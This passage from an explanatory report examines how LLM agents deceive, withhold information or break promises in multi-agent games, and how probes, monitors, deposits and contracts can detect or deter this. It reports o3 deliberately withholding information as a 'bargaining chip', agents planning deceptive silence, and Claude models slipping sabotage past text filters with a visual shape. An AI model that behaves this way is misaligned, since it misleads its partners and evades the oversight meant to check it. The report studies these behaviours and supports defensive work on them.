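Kept promises lower the probability that a partner is a deceiver. The odds start at 1 to 9. Each broken promise multiplies them by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each kept promise multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so three kept promises slightly more than cancel a broken one. A partner that has made two promises and broken both is probably a deceiver, but for one that has broken two out of ten the probability is only 2.5%.

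This calculation assumes that each failure is independent of the others, which is wrong for an agent with a lasting fault. Suppose one honest partner in ten has a faulty tool and always fails, while the rest never fail. The first broken promise again raises the probability that the partner is a deceiver to 36%, but the second lowers it to 22%, because a deceiver breaks only half its promises and is therefore less likely than a partner with a faulty tool to fail twice in a row.

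Wrong accusations do a lot of harm when most partners are honest. Suppose a kept promise is worth 1 to the receiver and a broken one is worth −2. An honest partner that keeps 90% of its promises is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per promise on average, and a deceiver that keeps half is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The receiver should stay if the probability that its partner is a deceiver is below 0.7/1.2, or 58%. It should therefore forgive a new partner's first broken promise but leave after a second in a row.

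If the receiver instead drops all 140 partners that break their first promise, it avoids losing 25 per round to the 50 deceivers but gives up a gain of 63 per round from the 90 honest partners. Dropping partners after their second broken promise is no better in the long run, because 61% of honest partners will break at least two of their first twenty promises.

A simple count of broken promises can miss a deceiver that breaks only the ones that matter, like the fraudulent online seller described earlier. If a deceiver keeps nine promises worth 1 each and breaks one worth 20, it fails as often as an honest partner would, and the calculation above lowers the probability that it is a deceiver from 10% to 0.3%.

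A receiver that knows deceivers behave this way should look at which promise failed. An honest partner whose failures are random has a 3.9% chance of keeping the nine small promises and breaking the large one, so this record raises the probability that the partner is a deceiver to 74%. However, large tasks may be harder, and if honest partners fail at half of them, the probability is only 36%.

### Failing to help when help is free

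In practice, the receiver doesn't know how often an honest agent would fail. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate inability from unwillingness by studying agents that lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds in a simulated company. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents could request pieces, send copies of their own and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. Sending a piece neither cost nor earned the sender anything, and the instructions told every agent to maximize the revenue of the whole system.

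A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. The researchers compared the models' results with this upper limit, then automated either the requests or the replies. They also searched the agents' private reasoning for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage.

| Model | Agents did everything | Requests automated | Replies automated | Thoughts with withholding phrases |
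|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every condition, which suggests it could not do the job. OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the ceiling when the system answered its requests, so it could evidently ask for information and submit tasks. It reached only 15% when the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were withholding information.

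There is fairly strong evidence that o3 withheld information deliberately. One of its agents noted that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip", although the simulation had no market. When the researchers paid senders a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece they sent, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. The bonus would not have had this effect if o3 had been unable to share.

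The case against o3-mini is much weaker. When its agents made their own requests, it did three times better, and the agents sent about 95 pieces for every 100 requests they received. Its private thoughts almost never mentioned withholding. Perhaps the automatic requests overwhelmed it. The evidence on GPT-5-mini is also unclear, because telling it exactly when to request, send and submit raised its output more (99%) than the bonus did (75%).

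Even o3 failed partly for reasons other than withholding. When requests were automated, its agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they already had all four pieces.

### Silence and vague wording

The agents in that experiment had made no promises, so they could withhold help without breaking one. Comparing promises with actions, as Shi and colleagues did in their one-shot games, cannot detect this. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues therefore let agents decide whether to say anything. Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes the method in detail.

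Four GPT-5.4 agents moved between four regions for ten rounds, gathering food and water for a shared settlement. Each could see only the region it was in. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, could send one public and one private message, and then acted. In the aligned groups, every agent's goal was to keep the settlement alive. In the competitive groups, every agent's goal was to end with the most resources. The mixed groups had two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one that only had to visit every region.

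| | Aligned | Mixed | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Messages counted as deceptive | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Agent-rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Planned cases with no deceptive message | 61% | 85% | 93% |

Surprisingly, agents with a common goal sent the highest share of messages classified as deceptive, probably in part because of how deception was defined. The classifier compared each claim with what the sender had seen itself. If an agent correctly repeated a colleague's report about a region it had never visited, the message counted as a fabrication. Under the published rules, saying it had "found" food could also count as a fabrication if the food had been there from the start. Agents that work together have good reason to pass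 on each other's reports, so 28.65% is not the share of messages that were lies.

Some of the claims really were false. In the first round of a trial with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, an agent reported three units of water in a forest that had none. It had not yet heard from any other agent and had nothing obvious to gain, so this looks like an error. Judging by the agents' plans, most of the aligned groups' false claims were probably errors too.

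In 93% of the rounds where competitive agents planned to deceive, they sent no deceptive message. Usually they planned to withhold information. Silence is a false signal only if other agents take it to mean that there is nothing to report, which is more likely in a team that expects its members to share warnings than in a group where everyone hoards information.

The rate of planned silence is also uncertain. The prompt never mentioned deception, but its instruction to consider what was "in your interest to share or keep private" may have suggested withholding information. The rate also depends heavily on how researchers interpret the plans. An early keyword search for terms such as "strategic" and "hide" was wrong about 94% of the time, because agents usually went on to behave truthfully. Shi replaced it with a language model that judged each plan. An appendix to the thesis gives 42% instead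 of 25% for competitive groups with the same survival rate and message volume, apparently from an earlier version of the classification.

A monitor will miss planned silence if it reads only an agent's messages, and unplanned false claims if it reads only the agent's plans. Shi recommends checking both the messages and the plans against what the agent has observed. The experimenters had a complete log of those observations, but an ordinary partner would not.

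Vague wording is harder still to classify. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 agents. In the game, a few hidden impostors kill crewmates, and the survivors hold meetings to decide whom to eject. A second model, Gemini, classed 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague language that misleads while remaining technically true. It classed 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealment of relevant facts.

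The researchers conclude that the agents preferred ambiguity to lying. But Gemini also classed 98% of what was said in the meetings as directives, such as a suggestion to check a particular room. A suggestion is neither true nor false, so the agents made few statements that could have been lies. The results also include crewmates, who had no role to hide, so some of the equivocation was probably honest uncertainty. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 statements agreed on only 73% of them.

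These studies all report deception, but they measure different things:

| Study | What counts as deception | Innocent behaviour it can include | Deception it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, one-shot games | An action that differs from the announcement | A change of plan that helps the group | Silence |
| Shi and colleagues, settlement game | A claim the sender's own observations do not support, or planned withholding | A true second-hand report | Withholding that the plan does not mention |
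| Milkowski and Weninger | Wording that a model judges false, evasive or incomplete | Honest uncertainty | Silence |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Promising cooperation and then choosing to defect, or passing off a chosen defection as an accident | A change of mind after the message | Silence |

### Judgement by other agents

Other agents can consider things that a simple record leaves out, such as whether an excuse is plausible. Games with hidden roles test how well they do this, because the experimenters know who the deceivers are.

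In *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), three of ten agents were traitors and knew who the other traitors were. Each night, the traitors eliminated one of the other agents, called the faithful. The survivors then talked and voted to eliminate a suspect. The instructions told traitors to deceive and faithful agents to be honest. All ten agents in a game ran on the same model, and each model played ten games.

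Faithful agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini voted for a traitor about 55% of the time, while those running on GPT-4o did so only 10% of the time. At the first vote, a faithful agent chooses among eight others, three of whom are traitors, so random guessing would be right 37.5% of the time. The GPT-4o agents would have done much better by voting at random.

Curvo suggests that GPT-4o is good at deceiving but bad at detecting deception. Because GPT-4o agents only played against one another, the experiment cannot show whether the traitors were persuasive, the victims were unusually gullible, or both. Games with different models playing together would help to settle this. Curvo also acknowledges that it is often unclear whether an agent is misdirecting others or just reasoning badly.

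Agents can also mistake a technical fault for sabotage. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in the AI Village, a public experiment in which 12 agents, each with its own computer, shared a group chat. The agents had to build a computer game together, but each day every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 had to sabotage the project by slipping in a reference to an egg. The others could vote out a suspect for the rest of the day.

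GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 searched one of GPT-5's scripts and claimed to find the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces. The agents voted GPT-5 out unanimously, although it was never a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got an egg into the game undetected on their second attempt. Opus used a visual shape, which the other agents' text filters could not catch.

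The evidence against GPT-5 was weak. With an ordinary die, each agent had a one-in-six chance of being a saboteur on a given day. If a determined search would find a suspicious pattern in almost anyone's code, finding one in GPT-5's is about equally likely whether it is guilty or innocent, so by Bayes' rule the probability of guilt should stay at about 17%. The unanimous vote added little, because the other agents were following DeepSeek's accusation and had no separate evidence.

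This was one informal game, so it cannot show how often such mistakes happen. But GPT-5's silence would have looked much the same to its partners as a competitive agent's silence in the settlement game.

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers who run a model can also train a classifier, known as a probe, on its activations. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used one to tell planned betrayals from the 25 cases, out of 1,261, in which the program had reversed a choice to cooperate. They compared it with classifiers trained on other evidence and tested them all on games not used in training. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

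| What the classifier used | Score |
|---|---|
| Activations | 1.00 |
| Facts given in the prompt | 0.76 |
| Wording of the message | 0.65 |
| Wording of the private reasoning | 0.50 |

When the researchers shuffled the labels, the activation probe's score fell to 0.39, so its original score did not come from a flaw in how they split the data.

The test of the private reasoning counted single words and pairs of words, so it could miss an intention that a careful reader would notice. With only 25 accidents, its score had an uncertainty range of 0.36 to 0.65. o3's private reasoning shows that written reasoning sometimes reveals an unwillingness to help.

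The probe's perfect score also calls for caution. Even if it correctly cleared 25 independent accidents, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 11%. If a probe with that rate caught every deceiver in the population described earlier, where 10% of partners are deceivers, only about half of the partners it flagged would be deceivers.

As noted earlier, the probe may have detected only the coming action, not deceit. A better test would compare agents that promise to cooperate but defect with agents that announce that they will defect and then do. Both groups make the same choice, so a probe that could still separate them would have to be using something else, such as a representation of the lie.

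A probe trained on one small model that was told to deceive might not recognise deception that a model arrives at by itself. Reading activations also requires access to the running model, so an agent dealing with another company's agent would normally have to judge it by its messages and actions.

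## Making promises to cooperate reliable

Susan gains 1 by breaking her promise to work hard, and in a single venture she faces no consequences afterwards. An arrangement can make such promises more reliable by reducing her gain from defecting, making it more likely that somebody will notice if she defects, or letting Roberto cooperate safely without relying on her word.

### Reducing the gain from defecting

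Suppose Susan and Roberto each give a deposit to a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who slacks. If the third party notices every breach, any deposit above 1 is enough to keep them both working. With a deposit of 1.5, if Roberto works, Susan gets 7 by working and 6.5 by slacking.

In practice, checks make mistakes. Suppose the third party catches only half of all breaches and wrongly penalises 10% of honest agents. With a deposit of D, Susan can expect 7 − 0.1D from working and 8 − 0.5D from slacking, so working is better only if D is above 2.5. In general, the deposit has to exceed

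gain from defecting / (share of breaches caught − share of honest agents penalised).

With a deposit of 2.5, honest agents lose about 0.25 a round to wrongful penalties, which is a quarter of what each gains when both work instead of both slacking.

| Breaches caught | Honest agents penalised | Deposit must exceed | Honest agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
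| 25% | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |

If the third party checks half as often, it catches 25% of breaches and penalises 5% of honest agents. The deposit then has to double, but honest agents lose no more on average, so a larger deposit can replace much of the checking. Only more accurate checks reduce the honest agents' loss. If checks penalise honest agents more than half as often as they catch breaches, honest agents lose more than 1 on average, and both partners would do better to slack without deposits.

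The third party could give a forfeited deposit to the other partner, which would compensate honest agents on average but give each partner a reason to accuse the other falsely. The deposit also has to grow with the stakes. In a venture ten times as large, it would have to exceed 10 with perfect checks and 25 with the imperfect ones, which would exclude honest agents with little money. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of test games for LLM agents, includes a game in which each side posts a deposit of 2 and loses it if it breaks the agreement.

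A contract can also make cooperation reliable, through payments between the partners. Suppose Susan and Roberto agree that anyone who slacks pays the other 2. If Roberto works, Susan gets 7 by working and 6 by slacking. If he slacks, she still gets 7 by working, because he pays her 2, and 6 by slacking, because their payments cancel out. Each now does better by working, whatever the other does. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Get It in Writing*. If agents can see everything that happens and have a rich enough choice of contracts, they reach the best joint result in every equilibrium where each agent's plan remains a best response at every stage.

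A contract protects nobody if a party can ignore it. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, tested this with a seller who can spend 8 to adapt a product for one buyer. Adapting the product raises its value to that buyer from 10 to 22 but doesn't change its value to anyone else. After the seller has adapted it, the buyer can offer just 1, and the seller is better off accepting than getting nothing. A seller who foresees this will not adapt the product.

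A contract that lets the buyer purchase at 15 and rules out any other sale solves the problem. The buyer will pay 15 for the adapted product but not for the original, so the seller earns 7 by adapting it. If the buyer can decline that price and make its own offer, the seller is no better protected than before. The table shows how often sellers adapted the product. The figures for people come from an earlier laboratory experiment with the same payoffs.

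| Terms | People | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0 of 288 |
| A price of 15 mentioned as a non-binding reference | not tested | 0 of 288 |
| Buyer may pay 15 or make its own offer | 67.2% | 0 of 288 |
| Buyer may pay 15 or buy nothing | 90.9% | 288 of 288 |

Many people invested under terms that did not protect them, but these models never did. Removing the instruction to maximize profit, or the statement that the deal was a one-off, hardly changed the result. A contract can even do harm. When the seller could name the final price, every seller adapted the product without a contract, but none did under a contract that gave the buyer the right to purchase at 15. Selling the adapted product at that price would have earned the seller 7, while the original product would have sold for about 10.

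### Contracts that agents write themselves

Yao and colleagues gave the agents ready-made terms, whereas Wyse, Bustos and colleagues had pairs of agents negotiate their own in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). Each agent had to cross a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One agent had mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, so on many boards at least one of them needed the other's help. They could promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but did not have to keep those promises.

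Without contracts, agents failed to honour 32% of the promised payments on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may not have been deliberate, because an agent could run out of chips.

The researchers then let the agents agree before the game on which squares they would pay for. In one version, a program carried out the agreed payments automatically. In another, the agreement was in ordinary language, and a separate model read the negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move.

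| | No contract | Contract in code | Contract in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents reached the goal | 60% | 79% | 57% |
| Both reached it when each needed the other | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| Promises outside the contract broken | 32% | 29% | 33% |

The coded contracts helped because agents had to rely less on promises. The promises they still made outside the contract were hardly more reliable than before. On boards where both agents needed help, each needed two chips from the other, but the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per agent. Agents with ordinary-language contracts often cited them as a reason not to trade further, and made half as many additional deals as agents with coded ones. An incomplete contract can therefore be worse than none if it makes agents think the problem is solved.

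Contracts also benefited one side more than the other. When only one agent needed help, coded contracts raised that agent's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the other's. Each model played only against itself, and all but one played each board only once, so small differences between the models mean little.

### Making defection easier to detect

Repeated play penalises defection without a deposit or contract, because a partner who notices it can stop cooperating. But repetition fails if the game is about to end, if defecting offers a much larger prize than usual, or if the partner cannot see what the other agent did. Repetition also doesn't reliably make LLM agents keep their word. Over ten rounds of the fishing game, Shi and colleagues found that Claude's rate of broken announcements fell from 95% to 41%, while GPT's fell only from 86% to 71%. In the volunteer's dilemma,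 GPT's rate rose from 10% to 33%.

A reputation system lets other partners withhold cooperation too. It works only if agents keep their identities, expect to need partners again, and leave accurate records that others can see. Existing systems for AI agents can fall well short of these conditions. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a public registry that had more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May 2026. Its scores were easy to fake, at a median cost of less than six US cents. Depending on the blockchain, 59% to 91% of reviewers appeared to belong to coordinated groups of fake accounts. The design includes a second registry for independent checks of agents' work, but the researchers found no working version of it on those blockchains.

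Another approach is to put one agent in charge of monitoring the rest. Seyedin and colleagues tested this by adding institutions one at a time to the public goods game described at the start, in which five agents each receive 20 tokens a round. They counted an agent as cooperating if it gave anything, so the number of tokens given is more informative. The table shows the average, out of 20, when all five agents ran on the same model and had no manager.

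| Model | No messages | Private messages only | Public messages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

Public messages raised the average contribution from 5.9 tokens to 14.5, although they changed neither the payoffs nor the chance of being caught. This is less surprising in a game of 20 rounds than in a single round, because agents can agree on a level of giving and keep to it as long as the others do. Qwen contributed more but was often dishonest, with 33.5% of its promises flagged as broken when all messages were public. Grok, the open defector mentioned earlier, had a broken-promise rate of only 0.9% across the whole study.

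The manager could see what each agent had contributed and spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, and each token took 3 from the target. Keeping all 20 tokens gained an agent 13.6, so the manager had to spend 5 tokens to make this unprofitable and could deter only two such agents. The punishment came out of the manager's earnings, so a selfish manager would punish only if it expected larger contributions later.

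Seyedin and colleagues report that adding a manager raised Grok's cooperation rate from 16% to 100% and Qwen's from 0% to between 56% and 76%. But agents in the groups with managers could also send messages, while those in the comparison groups could not. When agents could send messages but had no manager, Grok cooperated 95% of the time and Qwen 62%. Most of the improvement credited to enforcement may therefore have come from communication.

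Groups that mixed five models give better evidence, because their members could send messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, the mix that left out Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time, but the five that included it cooperated between 80.5% and 90% of the time. In the unmanaged groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models were giving almost nothing by the last round. However, four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager.

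Qwen's promises were still flagged as broken 13% to 33% of the time with a manager in place, even when it contributed more. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises when everyone could see who had been punished and why. When punished agents saw only that they had lost tokens, the rates of broken promises rose to 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3%, respectively.

Paying the manager 5 tokens a round led agents to trade favours for votes. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok offered private deals only when the job was paid. Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns and Claude's from 20 to 24, while GPT-4o made none in either case. Both sides did what they had agreed in only 18% of the deals the researchers could trace across the study.

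Elections did little to discipline managers. Groups running on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Averaged over the six models, agents earned 295 tokens above their starting balance with an elected manager and 302 with a permanent one.

The smaller differences in this study are weak evidence because each setup had only two to five trials. Two experiments included the same condition, with no manager and no messages, and Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other. The rise from 0% to 2% in Claude's broken promises could easily be due to chance, but Grok's increase from almost nothing to 19 tokens is less likely to be.

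### Relying less on trust

Roberto has less need to trust Susan if a mediator can act for them both. Suppose the mediator is a program that follows a public rule, and each of them can let it decide whether they work or slack. If both delegate, the program chooses work for both, and if only one does, it chooses slacking for that one. The table shows Susan's payoffs.

| | Roberto delegates | Roberto works | Roberto slacks |
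|---|---|---|---|
| Susan delegates | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Susan works | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Susan slacks | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse for Susan than deciding for herself, and it is better if Roberto delegates too. She does not have to believe anything he says. But both have to trust the mediator to follow its rule, and the mediator has to control their actions, which is easier with software than with people.

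When one agent does a job for another, they can also limit the need for trust by dividing the exchange into stages. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) studied exchanges that nobody enforces. Suppose Roberto hires Susan for a job that is worth 10 to him and costs her 6, at a price of 8. If he pays first, she can disappear with the money. If she works first, he can refuse to pay.

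Instead, Susan could deliver one part at a time and wait for payment before starting the next. Suppose Roberto would lose later business worth 0.5 if he cheated her. He has reason to make a final payment of up to 0.5. If he cheated one stage earlier, he would also lose his gain from the final part, which is 0.125 because he gains 0.25 from each 1 he spends on her work. He therefore has reason to make a second-to-last payment of up to 0.625. The limit grows by a quarter with each earlier stage, so eight stages are enough to cover the full price.

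The last payments have to be small because little of the exchange is left to lose by then. If Roberto expected no later business, even the smallest final payment would be unsafe, and the arrangement would unravel backward from there, as in the 1,000 ventures described earlier. Each part also has to be useful on its own. If Roberto spent 0.25 checking each part, eight checks would use up his entire gain of 2. Staging works in theory, but none of the experiments described here tested it on LLM agents.

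Escrow protects both sides by having a third party hold the payment until the work is done. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes using a program on a blockchain that releases the money once the worker submits a cryptographic proof of completion. This works better for a calculation than for a market report, because no such proof can establish the report's quality. Some systems therefore have another agent judge the work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, points out that the parties then have to trust the judge, which could take a bribe or secretly belong to the seller.

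Any of these arrangements works better if somebody can check the finished work. Checking only what agents said they would do would never have caught the false cooperator in the stag hunt, because it always announced "stag". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework for assigning tasks, recommends matching oversight to the task. An agent can safely delegate a mathematical proof to a stranger, because the proof is easy to check. Open-ended research requires a trusted partner or expensive supervision, and irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, require stricter controls.

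### How the arrangements compare

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same models and games. They proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each arrangement, although for reputation, the strictest version of this result requires records of more than a partner's own past actions. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium. They excluded cheap talk because it leaves defection dominant in a single game.

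The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests with another, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each tried to maximize its own points. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, except in the reputation games, where partners changed every round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

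For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the group voted on which to use. In the repeated games, agents could see the last three rounds, and there was an 80% chance of another round. A score of 0 in the table means payoffs were the same as if everyone had defected, and 1 means they were the same as if everyone had cooperated.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
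|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, the researchers applied replicator dynamics, so that more successful models became more common. Cooperation became almost universal under the three arrangements they could test this way. This happened because models that did badly, such as GPT-4o, became rare, not because any model learned to cooperate better.

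Reputation did worst, and giving agents more information made its results slightly worse. Agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Against a partner that had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. Showing agents whom their partner had been playing against did not help, even though the partner's defection might have been fair retaliation.

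Mediators and contracts often needed only one good proposal to work, because the group could vote for it. GPT-4o and Qwen did not consistently delegate to the chosen mediator, which partly explains why contracts did better at first. However, contracts divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56.

These scores are probably higher than the same arrangements would achieve in practice, because every agent could see what the others had done, contracts were always enforced, and neither checks nor enforcement reduced anyone's payoff. If a contract relied on the imperfect checks in the deposit example, honest agents would lose some of what they gained by cooperating.

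### Choosing rules for mixed groups

Agents from different developers may interpret an announcement differently, as Shi and colleagues suspected of Llama and its partners. A common rule would remove the uncertainty. It could require each announcement to carry a label showing whether it is a forecast or a commitment and, if it is a commitment, what the sender loses by breaking it.

The rule could also let agents withdraw an announcement before a deadline. In the volunteer's dilemma, an honest agent that had to announce its withdrawal would let the others know that they were still needed. The results from Yao and colleagues suggest that recent models would consider whether terms are binding, but they do not show that a label would improve cooperation without a penalty to enforce it. None of the experiments described here tested such a labelling rule in a mixed group.

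Designers also have to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose Roberto is willing to work with honest partners, but 10% of his possible partners are deceivers. A check always identifies a deceiver and reduces his payoff by 0.25. If he finds a deceiver, he slacks and gets 6. The table shows his average payoff when he loses 1 by trusting a deceiver, as in the original game, and when he loses 10.

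| Loss from trusting a deceiver | Trust everyone | Check everyone | Trust nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | 6.65 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 5.90 | 6.65 | 6.00 |

When the possible loss is small, Roberto does best to trust everyone, and trusting no one is by far the worst choice. Routine suspicion can therefore do more damage than the occasional deceiver, as it did when warnings about traitors made it harder for honest agents to agree on a number. But when the possible loss is large, checking everyone is best and trusting everyone is worst. The share of deceivers may also rise above 10% if they learn that nobody is checking. Occasional random checks, backed by a deposit large enough to deter deception, would let Roberto trust most partners without attracting more deceivers.
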